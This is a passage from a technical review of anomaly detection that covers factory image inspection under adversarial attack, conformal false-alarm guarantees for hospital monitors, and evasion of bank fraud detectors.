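All these results are for MVTec AD, but they can't be used to rank the defences because PatchGuard was tested against changes four times as large. The attacks on COBRA and PatchGuard ran for 1,000 steps.

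AdvRAD's figure is probably too high. It averaged 96.9% on four of the categories under PGD, but 75.6% under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, in a version designed for detectors that use random noise. COBRA and PatchGuard held up better. On MVTec AD, none of the other attacks in their main tests brought the AUROC for detecting defective products more than two points below the PGD figure. But COBRA's result for carpet is odd, with an AUROC of 60.7% on clean photographs and 84.9% under attack. An attacker who can leave a photograph unchanged should never improve detection, so the attack must have failed to find the most harmful changes.

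### The cost on ordinary photographs

Mirzaei and colleagues describe the loss of clean performance as slight and worthwhile where robustness is vital, and Nafez and colleagues take a similar view. In the COBRA tests, clean AUROC was 99.1% for PatchCore and 89.1% for COBRA. COBRA therefore gives a good product a higher anomaly score than a defective one in 10.9% of pairs, about twelve times PatchCore's 0.9%. For pills, COBRA's clean AUROC was 57.7%, not much better than guessing, compared with 96.6% for PatchCore.

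Adversarial training accounts for only some of this gap. When Mirzaei and colleagues trained COBRA without attacks, its average clean AUROC on ten other image datasets rose from 84.1% to 90.7%. PatchCore also benefits from a network pretrained on a huge collection of images, while COBRA and PatchGuard are trained from scratch. But a manufacturer choosing between the finished detectors would still face the whole gap.

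In Baitieva and colleagues' results, detectors with a clean AUROC of 88% to 90% passed between 17% and 57% of good parts at thresholds that missed 2% of defective ones, depending on the detector and dataset. At those rates, a factory making 10,000 good parts a day would have to recheck at least 4,300 of them. Robust detectors might do somewhat better or worse at that threshold, but a manufacturer would need a specific reason to accept that much rechecking.

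### Who would alter the pixels?

None of the three papers explains who would carry out this attack in a factory. The attacker would need a copy of the detector and access to the photographs between the camera and the detector, and would have to compute a separate change for each product without holding up the line. The strongest test of COBRA ran 1,000 steps from each of ten starting points, though an attack on an undefended detector would probably need far fewer.

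An intruder on the factory network might want defective brake parts to reach customers. But someone who can alter the photographs can probably also replace them with photographs of good parts. A replayed photograph is harder to detect than a replayed sensor reading in a water plant, because one brake disc looks much like the next. Adversarial training doesn't help against this, because the detector receives a genuine picture of a good part. The intruder might also be able to raise the detector's threshold or change its output from "reject" to "accept".

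A supplier might want to get faulty parts past a customer's inspection. The supplier doesn't control how the part is photographed, so a pattern added to fool the detector would have to work in different positions and lighting. Polishing out a scratch would be easier than designing such a pattern. An employee under pressure to meet a quota could override the alarms, and a saboteur who wanted to stop production could disable the computers.

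The best argument for robustness is that a factory can't list every attacker in advance, and a detector that fails completely after an invisible change is a poor basis for a safety decision. An invisible change might also escape checks that would catch a swapped photograph, such as a comparison of serial numbers. But a person who reviewed the photograph could still see the defect. Mirzaei and colleagues also mention autonomous driving, and Nafez and colleagues mention medical imaging. The attackers and their options may be different in those fields, which is a good reason to continue the research but does not justify requiring robustness in factory cameras.

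### Changes in lighting, camera and product

A factory camera's images change even when nobody attacks the system. Lamps age, someone knocks the camera out of position, or a new batch of material has a slightly different finish. *ISP-AD*, which introduces a dataset of screen-printing defects, warns that most public datasets favour ideal imaging conditions and so make detectors look more useful in factories than they are.

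A newer benchmark, MVTec AD 2, directly tests how detectors handle changes in lighting. It has more than 8,000 photographs of eight kinds of product, and MVTec notes that the test lighting may not appear in the training data. One test set uses regular lighting, and another shows the same scenes under varied lighting. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025), in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*, report that the best methods averaged below 60% on AU-PRO, which measures how much of each defect a detector marks while wrongly marking few normal pixels.

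Detectors can perform much worse when the lighting changes. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that the detector MSFlow had a 51.1% lower AU-PRO under mixed lighting than under regular lighting. This is presumably a relative drop, since the scores were low to begin with. *SuperADD* (2026) was an entry in a competition that ranked detectors separately on the two test sets, because performance often degrades when the lighting changes.

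Other results are milder. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) compares two versions of a detector under each lighting condition. The worst condition lowered AUROC by 6.7 points for one version and 2.5 for the other, and overexposure slightly raised it for both. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the plain backgrounds in MVTec AD with random textures, a more drastic change than most factories make, which lowered popular detectors' scores by between 1.7 and 16 points.

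These losses are much smaller than the losses under attack, but AUROC may not show the most disruptive effect of a change in lighting. Suppose good products score between 1 and 3, defective ones score between 6 and 9, and the threshold is 4. A dimmer lamp then adds 3 to every score. Every defective product still scores higher than every good one, so AUROC stays at 100%, but almost every good product now triggers an alarm. *Reproducing INP-Former* compares good and defective products under the same lighting, so its AUROC figures would not show this problem, which a manufacturer with a fixed threshold would notice within minutes.

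Nobody seems to have counted how often factory detectors fail because of ordinary changes and how often because of attacks. But lamps age in every factory, and an attacker who alters pixels is so far hypothetical, so it is reasonable to treat ordinary changes as the more likely cause of failure and to test for them first.

### Does robustness to attack help with ordinary changes?

A detector that withstands every change of up to 2/255 also withstands sensor noise of that size. Changes in lighting are far larger. To simulate them, the supplement to *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) multiplies brightness by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. Halving the brightness of a mid-grey pixel moves it from 128 to 64, a change 32 times COBRA's test limit and eight times PatchGuard's. Robustness within those limits therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to dimmer lighting, although the training might still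 help with it.

The closest experiment tested whether training on noise protects a detector against attacks. Cao and colleagues trained two ordinary detectors on photographs with added random noise, some of it stronger than the attack. On four categories, the detectors' clean AUROC stayed at about 98% and 99%, but under attack it fell below 3% for both. Training on noise did not prepare them for the attack, which fits the earlier arithmetic, since random changes mostly cancel out while an attacker's changes add up. The experiment did not test whether training against attacks helps with noise or lighting.

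There seems to be no published test of COBRA, PatchGuard or AdvRAD under the changed lighting of MVTec AD 2. COBRA could do worse than an ordinary detector in some conditions, because it uses heavy blur and added noise, among other distortions, to make synthetic anomalies. It therefore learns to treat a badly blurred photograph of a good product as a defect. That might help reveal a camera that has slipped out of focus, but it would also stop good products.

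A manufacturer can test how the detector handles ordinary changes by dimming the lamps and moving the camera slightly, then measuring recall and the false-alarm rate at the threshold actually in use. It would be reasonable to require suppliers to report those figures before a factory installs the detector. Another easy check would be to run a known good part and a known defective one past the camera at the start of each shift. This could reveal a failing lamp or a threshold that someone had raised, but not an attacker who altered only selected photographs.

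## Hospital monitors: guarantees on the false-alarm rate

A false alarm in intensive care calls a nurse away from another patient. Statisticians can prove an upper limit on how often any kind of detector raises an alarm on normal data. The proof assumes that new patients resemble those in the reference data, but in hospitals they often don't.

### How many alarms a ward gets

A bedside monitor tracks a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen. It raises an alarm when a measurement crosses a limit or when its software detects a dangerous rhythm. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days in March 2013. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, most of them silent messages on a screen. About 380,000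 were audible, or 187 per bed per day.

Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six serious heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false, so precision was about 11%. The 11,251 false alarms came from 48,173 hours of monitoring, so the false-alarm rate was only roughly 0.065% if every ten seconds counts as one reading.

One patient produced 45% of the checked alarms. This patient's heartbeat gave a weak signal in six of the seven available leads (views of the heart from different electrodes), so the monitor undercounted the beats, although the signal in the seventh lead was strong enough for it to count them. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were false.

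In a more recent count in Berlin, from November 2020 to March 2021, Wunderlich, Frey and colleagues (2024, *Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units*) found 122 alarms per bed per day in standard units and 151 in units set up for COVID-19. The totals exclude ventilator alarms, which the system had failed to store correctly, and nobody judged whether the alarms were true. The two hospitals counted different things, so the difference between 187 and 122 does not show that monitors have improved.

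Many true alarms are also of no use, and a limit on false alarms would not reduce them. After excluding one patient whose implanted device was already stopping each episode, Drew and colleagues counted 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal heart rhythm. Only 12 of those episodes lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines call for treatment.

### How staff respond

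In 2010, an American hospital patient had a cardiac arrest after several low-heart-rate alarms that none of the staff on duty remembered hearing. According to Drew and colleagues, federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue, the loss of sensitivity that comes from hearing too many alarms, contributed to the patient's death.

The evidence for alarm fatigue beyond individual cases is weaker than the frequent use of the term suggests. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* that little empirical data supported its existence in hospitals. They also cited psychology experiments in which people quickly learned to ignore alarms, or to respond more slowly, when many were false.

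Bonafide then led a study that filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 patients at a children's hospital in Philadelphia. According to HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017), almost all of the 11,745 alarms were valid, but only 50 were critical. The median response time was 10.4 minutes, but nurses responded to the critical alarms in about a minute on average, so some of the delay was probably good judgement. Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reports that nurses responded faster if they had previously responded to an alarm that needed intervention, as one would expect if people learn from how often alarms matter.

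Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, studied alarm load and response times in three Swedish emergency departments. In the two busier ones, a monitor raised an alarm every 30 seconds on average, usually because of a technical problem such as a loose electrode. Staff took a median of 132 seconds to confirm a less severe clinical alarm, and one second longer for every 4.8 additional alarms per hour. For the most severe alarms, the increase was one second for every 128 additional alarms per hour. These differences are small, and alarm load may not be the cause, since busy hours also bring more work.

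In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive care nurses silenced, delayed or ignored 61% of alarms before training and 53% after it. *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi* found that nurses struggled to tell false alarms from real ones and sometimes changed the thresholds or turned the alarms off. A proven limit on false alarms applies only to the calculated threshold, so it no longer holds once a nurse changes it.

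### A p-value from held-out normal scores

To calculate a threshold with a proven limit, an engineer trains a detector on some of the normal data and then uses it to score n other normal observations that played no part in the training. A new observation gets the conformal p-value

p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

If 3 of 99 held-out scores are at least as high as the new one, p = (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.04. A hospital that raises an alarm whenever p is at most 0.05 would raise one here.

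The proof takes only a few lines. It assumes exchangeability, meaning that someone could shuffle the new normal observation and the held-out ones without changing their joint distribution. The new score is then equally likely to be the highest of the n + 1 scores, the second highest, and so on down to the lowest. If it is the highest, p is 1/(n + 1), and if it is the second highest, p is 2/(n + 1). Each of the n + 1 possible values of p therefore has the same probability, so for any limit α

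P(p ≤ α) = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ / (n + 1) ≤ α

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Ties can only make p larger. If the hospital raises an alarm whenever p is at most α, the false-alarm rate is at most α on average. The proof doesn't use the shape of the score distribution or any property of the detector. By contrast, the chi-square test on power grids needs independent, normally distributed meter errors of known size.

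With a reading every ten seconds, a limit of 1% allows 86 false alarms per patient per day. The San Francisco monitors raised fewer than six a day for the six rhythms that the nurses checked. To set the limit at those monitors' rate of 0.065%, a hospital would need more than 1,500 held-out readings, because the smallest possible p with n held-out readings is 1/(n + 1).

The method is better suited to scores that a hospital calculates a few times a day. *From Sentiment to Signal* recommends that staff agree on an alert budget before anyone trains a model. It gives the example of a 20-bed unit that scores each patient six times a day, producing 120 scores daily. If staff will tolerate two alerts a day, the alert rate can be at most 1.7%. Raising an alarm when p ≤ 1/60 would keep false alerts to two a day on average, and 59 held-out scores are enough to reach a p-value that small.

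### The rate one hospital gets

The limit holds on average over the sets of held-out scores that hospitals might collect, but each hospital has only one set. If its scores happen to be low, the threshold will be too low for as long as the hospital uses it. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses an earlier result to describe this variation. If scores are continuous and observations independent, a hospital's actual false-alarm rate follows a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down.

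| Held-out scores | 95% range of actual rates for a 1% limit | False alarms per 10,000 normal readings |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.03% to 3.7% | 3 to 370 |
| 999 | 0.5% to 1.7% | 50 to 170 |
| 9,999 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 80 to 120 |

The 20-bed unit with 59 held-out scores could get anywhere from almost no false alerts to about seven a day. With 1,199 held-out scores, the range would be about one to three a day.

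Bates and colleagues propose a correction that increases the p-values so that the limit on the false-alarm rate holds for a chosen share of held-out sets, such as 90%, instead of only on average. With 1,000 held-out scores, the correction raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. A hospital that wants this stronger guarantee therefore has to accept more missed anomalies or collect more data.

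### Limiting the share of alarms that are false

A nurse notices how many alarms are false, not how many normal readings passed without one. The false discovery rate is the expected share of alarms that are false, counted as zero when there are no alarms. The usual way to control it is the Benjamini-Hochberg rule. Someone takes a batch of m p-values, sorts them from smallest to largest, and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest satisfies

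p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kq/m

where q is the target. The rule raises an alarm on the k observations with the smallest p-values.

A cut-off of t flags at most about mt normal observations. If k observations have p-values at or below t, the share of false alarms is about mt/k. The rule raises as many alarms as possible while keeping this estimate at or below q.

Conformal p-values in a batch are not independent, because they all use the same held-out scores. If those scores happen to be low, every p-value in the batch is too small. Bates and colleagues proved that the rule still meets its target on average if the normal observations themselves are independent. But the shared scores invalidate Fisher's test, which combines many p-values to decide whether a batch contains any anomaly. When a large batch has three times as many new observations as there are held-out scores, the test's false-alarm rate is 20.5%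 instead of the nominal 5%.

If 10 of 10,000 readings are anomalies and the target is 10%, the tenth-smallest p-value must be at most 10 × 0.1/10,000 = 0.0001 for the rule to flag exactly those ten. With n held-out normal readings, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the hospital needs at least 9,999 of them.

| Held-out normal readings | Smallest possible p-value | Fewest alarms the rule can raise |
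|---|---|---|
| 999 | 0.001 | 100 |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 | 10 |
| 99,999 | 0.00001 | 1 |

With 999 held-out readings, the rule must raise at least 100 alarms if it raises any, and at least 90 of those would be false because there are only ten anomalies. It meets the 10% target by almost always raising no alarms, however extreme the anomalies are. Even 9,999 held-out readings are barely enough. If nine of the anomalies are the only readings that score higher than every held-out reading, the rule usually raises no alarms.

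The rule also works only on a complete batch. That suits a technician who checks yesterday's recordings, but a bedside alarm can't wait for 10,000 readings. Treating each reading as its own batch (m = 1) would avoid the wait, but the rule would then raise an alarm whenever p is at most 0.1. At one reading every ten seconds, that could mean 864 false alarms per patient per day.

### Getting more held-out scores from the same data

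Setting aside 9,999 normal readings for calibration leaves fewer for training. *Uncertainty Quantification in Anomaly Detection with Cross-Conformal p-Values* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2024) adapts resampling methods that use each observation for both. In the cross-validation version, an engineer divides the data into, say, ten parts and trains ten detectors, each on nine of the parts. Each detector scores the remaining part, so every observation gets a held-out score. A final detector trained on all the data scores new observations.

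A hospital with 2,000 normal recordings could hold out half of them and reach a smallest possible p-value of about 0.001, or use resampling and reach about 0.0005. Hennhöfer and Preisach report that on benchmark datasets their methods generally detected more anomalies than a simple split, while keeping the false discovery rate at its target on average. They also repeat the common advice that 1,000 held-out observations are enough for most applications, which is poor advice for a hospital looking for ten anomalies among 10,000 readings.

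These methods are becoming easier to use. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) presents nonconform, a software package that adds conformal p-values and control of the false discovery rate to existing detectors. It includes methods based on simple data splits and others that allow for some kinds of distribution shift.

### Patients who differ from the reference group

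Even when exchangeability holds, the average false-alarm rate can be low while one patient's rate is very high. Suppose 100 patients have equal numbers of readings, and 99 of them have a false-alarm rate of 0.5% while the other has a rate of 50%. The overall rate is just under 1%, so the hospital meets its limit, but about half of the false alarms come from one patient. Something similar happened in San Francisco, where one patient produced 45% of the checked alarms.

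Another San Francisco patient had persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, and a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135 beats per minute. Nobody adjusted the alarm limit of 130, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days, counting silent messages. A hospital could keep a separate set of held-out readings for patients with atrial fibrillation, and the guarantee on the false-alarm rate would then apply within that group. However, each group would need thousands of its own readings, and some patients are unusual in ways that no existing group covers.

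If a ward's mix of patients differs from the reference group's in a known way, the hospital can weight the held-out scores. *ConfHit* (2026) cites work that extends conformal p-values to this situation, known as covariate shift. For example, if people over 80 make up 20% of the reference group but 60% of the ward, each of their scores gets a weight of 3, and everyone else's gets 0.5. The p-value is the total weight of the scores at least as high as the new one, divided by the total weight of all scores, with the new score counted in both totals. With 1,000 held-out scores, the smallest possible p-value for a patient over 80 rises from about 0.001 to 0.003.

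Weighting by age works only if normal readings from patients of the same age have the same distribution in the ward and the reference group. It can't correct for a ward whose over-80s are sicker than those in the reference group unless the weights also account for how sick patients are.

### Readings close together in time

A heart rate measured now is usually close to the one measured a second ago, so the order of the readings matters, which violates exchangeability. At one reading per second, collecting 9,999 readings from a single patient takes less than three hours, and the patient may be asleep the whole time. When the patient wakes and moves, hundreds of consecutive readings could raise false alarms.

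One remedy is to count alarms over longer periods. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* divides each patient's stay into eight-hour blocks and counts at most one alarm per block, based on the block's highest score. A hospital could then calculate a conformal p-value for each block by comparing its highest score with those of earlier normal blocks. A full 20-bed unit produces 60 blocks a day, so it would need about 167 days to collect 9,999. Blocks from the same patient would still resemble each other, and a nurse could not wait for a block to end before responding.

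A short delay is a simpler way to reduce alarms, though it does not restore the proof. In *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, 87% of the clinical alarms in a Kenyan neonatal unit lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have prevented most of them, but it would also have delayed the alarms that mattered.

### When normal data change

Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, use a limit that does not require exchangeability. Each old score gets a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and

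false-alarm probability ≤ α + Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

Here dᵢ, also between 0 and 1, measures how much the joint distribution of the scores would change if the new score and the i-th old score were swapped. If the scores are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the original limit applies.

If half of a hospital's 1,000 old scores come from before it changed its sensors, dᵢ might be 0.2 for those and zero for the rest. With equal weights, a limit of 1% becomes about 11%. Giving the older half a weight of zero brings the limit back to 1%, but leaves only 500 scores. Nobody knows the values of dᵢ in practice, so the formula is more useful for choosing weights than for calculating a limit a hospital could rely on.

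Martinez Gil and colleagues obtain their scores from foundation models, large forecasting models that other researchers have already trained on many kinds of time series. The score is the difference between the forecast and the actual value. Their method regularly adjusts the weights so that recent p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for normal data. These are the results for one forecasting model, averaged over seven groups of benchmark data:

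| How forecast errors become alarms | False-alarm rate | Calibration error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a bell curve | 12.3% | 0.075 | 0.72 |
| Ordinary conformal p-values | 11.1% | 0.038 | 0.86 |
| Weights that adapt | 7.7% | 0.025 | 0.91 |

Adapting the weights reduced calibration error, the gap between the intended and actual false-alarm rates, by about a third compared with ordinary conformal p-values. The reported false-alarm rates and F1 scores are for thresholds the researchers chose afterwards to maximise F1, which a hospital could not do. Point adjustment also inflates the F1 scores, as it does for the time-series certificate. A false-alarm rate of 7.7% would be far too high for a bedside monitor, and the rate varied widely between datasets. The formula takes the weights as given, but the method learns them from earlier scores, so the measured calibration is better evidence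 for the method than the formula is.

The weights can also adapt to an anomaly. Martinez Gil and colleagues observe that their method detects the transition to an abnormal state and then quickly adjusts, which they consider an advantage because it produces fewer alarms. If a patient's oxygen level drops and stays low, the alarms could therefore stop while the patient is still in danger. That would be reasonable if a nurse had already come, but the method has no information about whether anyone has.

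Bates and colleagues used simulated and previously collected data, and the resampling and foundation-model studies used benchmarks, so none of these results comes from the bedside. Such tests can show whether the false-alarm rate is close to its limit, but not whether nurses would respond faster. To find that out, a hospital would have to run the new alarms on some wards and the old ones on others, and compare response times.

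### Anomalies among the reference data

An unnoticed anomaly among the held-out readings usually makes the detector raise too few alarms. In the example with 10,000 readings, suppose that one of the 9,999 held-out readings comes from a dangerous rhythm that nobody recognised, and that it scores higher than all ten new anomalies. The smallest p-value any of the ten can get is then 0.0002. The Benjamini-Hochberg rule would raise an alarm only if at least 20 readings had similarly low p-values, so this one bad reading would usually make the detector miss all ten anomalies.

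Martinez Gil and colleagues suggest an adjustment when the hospital knows an upper bound on the share of anomalies in its past data. If that share is at most 1%, a p-value of 0.012 might have been as low as 0.002 with clean data. But if the hospital subtracts the full 1% when the true share is lower, it will raise too many false alarms.

A similar risk arises when a clinician reviews the highest held-out scores and deletes the suspicious ones. If a hospital with 999 held-out scores and a 1% limit deletes the ten highest, and all ten came from normal readings, the expected false-alarm rate rises to 1.9%. The clinician should delete a reading only with evidence of a real problem, such as a matching entry in the patient's record. A high score is not enough, because some normal readings have high scores, and the limit is accurate only if the held-out data include them.

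### Missed anomalies

The proof that conformal p-values limit the false-alarm rate applies only to normal data, so it does not guarantee any minimum recall. For example, a detector that gives every reading a random score still has valid conformal p-values. With a 1% limit, it raises an alarm on at most 1% of normal readings and at most 1% of cardiac arrests.

An attacker can therefore evade the detector without violating the guarantee, as with the chi-square test in a power grid. If someone replaced a deteriorating patient's readings with a recording from a healthy hour, the detector would give the recording ordinary p-values, and the false discovery rate could stay below its target while the patient went untreated.

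A hospital has to measure recall separately, using recordings of real emergencies, and it may have few of them. In the San Francisco study, five intensive care units recorded only 12 true ventricular tachycardia alarms that lasted at least 30 seconds in a month, from six patients. If a new detector caught all 12, its true recall could still be as low as 74% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval), even if the 12 were independent. The estimate would also be too optimistic if the old monitors had missed other episodes, because those would not be among the 12.

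## Payment fraud: attackers who adapt, and cases passed to a person

Banks face fraud every day, and some fraudsters change their methods within minutes of a failed payment. Unlike most users of anomaly detectors, banks eventually learn which payments were fraudulent. They can use that information to estimate the probability that a payment is fraudulent and decide when a person should check it.

### How a bank decides on a payment

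Suppose a customer who usually spends about €40 twice a week tries to send €900 to a new account at three in the morning. The bank's software applies rules that people have written, such as refusing any card reported stolen. It also calculates features that describe the payment, such as its amount, and features that summarise the customer's history, such as the average payment over the past month.

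A supervised model, trained on past payments labelled as fraudulent or legitimate, turns these features into a fraud score. An anomaly detector compares them with the customer's usual behaviour, so it can react to kinds of fraud missing from the labelled data. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) models a system in which a payment goes through only if both the rules and the learned model accept it. Another design uses an autoencoder to rank payments by anomaly score. Analysts check the top of the list, and their verdicts become training labels for a random forest, a supervised model that combines the votes of many decision trees.

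Labels arrive late because investigators can check only a small share of payments, and the bank learns about most other frauds when customers complain. A cardholder may not notice a strange payment until the monthly statement, and the victim of an investment scam may believe in the investment for months. Until the customer complains, the fraud counts as a legitimate payment, so a bank that retrains too soon trains its model to accept similar frauds.

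### Fraud that the customer authorises

A joint report by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank (EBA, 2025) put payment fraud in the European Economic Area at €4.2 billion in 2024, or about 0.002% of the value of all payments, up from €3.5 billion in 2023. Since 2020, EU rules have required strong customer authentication for many electronic payments. Customers must prove their identity in two ways, such as with a password and a phone. Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the area, where the law does not require such authentication.

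A fraudster who can't pass these checks can persuade the customer to pass them, for example by phoning and pretending to work for the bank. According to Payment Expert (2025), such manipulation accounted for more than half the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, a much larger share than in 2023. Most card fraud still involves criminals using stolen details themselves (Cyprus Mail, 2025).

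The 2024 totals are mixed evidence of a shift toward transfer fraud. Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From The EBA And ECB Joint 2025 Report* gives a 24% rise in the value of fraudulent transfers and a 4% rise for cards, but the resulting losses rose by 16% for transfers and 29% for cards, according to the EBA. The trend is clearer in the second half of 2025, when transfer fraud in the euro area rose by about 15% and card fraud fell slightly, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026). WAM's *Value of fraudulent transactions rises by 35% to €369 million in 2025* (2026) reports that the number of fraudulent transfers in Belgium rose by 47% in 2025.

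The EBA concludes that fraudsters are adapting, but national totals can't show that any particular fraudster changed methods, and transfer fraud would also grow if people made more transfers. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) has more direct evidence from 2,880 annotated payment histories. In one group, consisting mostly of evasion cases, the median time between a rejection and the next adjusted attempt was 4.8 minutes, compared with 22.8 hours elsewhere. In one history, the next attempt after a rejection used a new card on the same device. After a second rejection, both the card and the device changed, but the internet address stayed the same. Other fraudsters slowly built up ordinary-looking activity before misusing an account. These histories don't show how common either tactic is, because the researchers selected them.

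A customer who has been tricked uses their own phone, home network and correct password, so those features look normal. The fraudster has evaded part of the detector without altering any data, so training a model to withstand altered data would not help. The bank has to rely on whatever is still unusual, such as the amount or the new recipient.

### Evading a bank's detector

In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020), Carminati, Santini and colleagues tested six detectors on real transfers from one banking group. They trained the detectors on data from October 2014 to January 2015 and attacked them in February. The bank had removed known frauds, so the researchers added simulated ones designed with the bank's experts. Each detector flagged the 1% of payments with the highest scores, because that is about as many as a bank's staff can typically inspect.

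In the study, the attacker has taken over a customer's account with malware or a stolen password and can read a month of past payments. The attacker doesn't know the bank's detector, so trains a random forest on an older set of payments from 2012 and 2013 as a substitute. The attacker chooses amounts and times, tests each planned payment on the substitute, and sends only those it accepts. The researchers tried several strategies, including up to 20 payments of €2,500 per victim and up to five of €15,000.

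| Detector | Recall on ordinary simulated frauds | Payments missed, €2,500 each | Victims with at least one alarm, €2,500 each | Payments missed, €15,000 each | Victims with at least one alarm, €15,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96% | 63% | 93% | 62% | 68% |
| Neural network | 87% | 85% | 44% | 88% | 22% |
| XGBoost (decision trees built in sequence) | 94% | 80% | 69% | 87% | 26% |
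| Logistic regression | 46% | 100% | 0% | 98% | 5% |
| Autoencoder with random forest | 90% | 54% | 100% | 84% | 36% |
| Banksealer, the bank's own system | 12% | 95% | 6% | 75% | 26% |

The neural network and XGBoost had similar recall to the random forest on ordinary frauds but missed many more of the evasive payments. The combination with an autoencoder detected every attack that used many small payments, but only 36% of those that used a few large ones. The attacks with large payments also stole more money, so a fraudster who can choose would use large payments.

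Knowing how the bank calculated its features did not help the attacker much. An attacker with a complete copy of each detector evaded all six every time by sending only payments that the copy accepted. As with water plants, the useful comparison is then how much damage an undetected attacker can do, measured here in money stolen. With payments of €15,000, the attacker stole €7.7 million of a possible €24 million against the random forest and €23.2 million against logistic regression. The attacker stole only €5.3 million against Banksealer, one of the worst detectors in the table, so the best detector depends on what the attacker knows.

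Carminati and colleagues think that the chance of an alarm would deter real fraudsters, because they risk prosecution. It might not deter someone working from another country through other people's accounts, since an alarm could mean losing only one victim. The need for a bank's private data is probably a bigger obstacle. The experiment also covers only one bank and uses simulated frauds.

### Learning from stolen cards

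A card thief usually lacks the customer's payment history, so Lunghi and colleagues designed an attack that doesn't need it. The attacker sees the fixed details of a stolen card, chooses the amount and other details of a payment, and submits it as a real fraud. A reinforcement learning algorithm then uses the result to favor choices that succeeded over those that failed. The altered payments don't need to look normal to a person, since investigators see so few of them.

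Lunghi and colleagues report that the attack was effective on three datasets against two detection systems. However, a thief can lose a card with each failed attempt. The algorithm also attacks a fixed detector, whereas banks update theirs, so a successful pattern may stop working.

Tests of this kind can make a vulnerable model look almost perfectly safe if they ignore which changes are possible. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) attacked a model that predicts loan defaults. A loan's monthly instalment has to match its size, term and interest rate, so an attack that changes one number usually creates an impossible loan. When they ran an ordinary attack and discarded the impossible loans, an average of 3.7 successful examples remained. An attack that kept these numbers consistent and changed only the fields a borrower controls produced 2,832.3.

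On a dataset of online card payments, respecting the constraints also produced more valid attacks, but they were suppressed when the attacker could alter only the fields that a fraudster can change. The results for loans therefore don't carry over to payments. Adversarial training was the strongest defence that Zeng and colleagues tested, while clipping extreme values was unreliable. Newer models may not solve the problem either, since *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) found that models pretrained on many tables were generally easier to evade than the best older ones, on data that included loans but not payments.

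There is little public evidence on how well attacks work against banks' current systems. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) found few studies of attacks on fraud detectors and noted that confidentiality prevents researchers from sharing results.

### Confidence in a single verdict

A bank could use the stability formula from Perini and colleagues to decide which payments to pass to a person. The formula estimates how often a retrained detector would give the same verdict. To test it, the researchers drew 1,000 random subsets of the training data for each of 21 datasets and three kinds of detector, trained a detector on each subset, and counted how often each test observation got the same verdict.

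The formula's average squared error was 0.020, compared with 0.027 for assuming that no verdict would change. It did better than that assumption in 52 of 63 comparisons. The improvement was modest, probably because retraining leaves most verdicts unchanged.

The formula behaves oddly when engineers assume that the training data contain no anomalies. The threshold is then the highest training score. If a new payment outscores all n training payments, the formula puts the probability of an alarm after retraining at

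((n + 1)/(n + 2))ⁿ

which approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as n grows. A payment slightly more unusual than any in the training data gets the same 37% as one that is a thousand times more unusual, because only rank matters.

*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Rejection* turns this measure into a deferral rule. If P is the estimated probability that a retrained detector would raise an alarm, the rule withholds a verdict when

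|2P − 1| ≤ 1 − 2e⁻ᵀ

The experiments used T = 32, so the detector decides a case only if the chance of a reversal is below about one in 80 trillion. With 1,000 training payments and an expected anomaly share of 1%, the rule defers roughly the top 5% of scores, including the highest possible score, so the detector never raises an alarm on its own. With a million training payments, it defers only about 0.15% of payments, all with scores close to the alarm threshold.

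The paper also proves an upper limit on the share of deferred cases. To the width of the deferred range, the limit adds a margin of

2√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

where δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. For δ = 5%, the margin is 8.6 percentage points with 1,000 training payments and about 0.3 points with a million. A bank that can review 1% of payments would therefore need a large training set for the limit to be useful.

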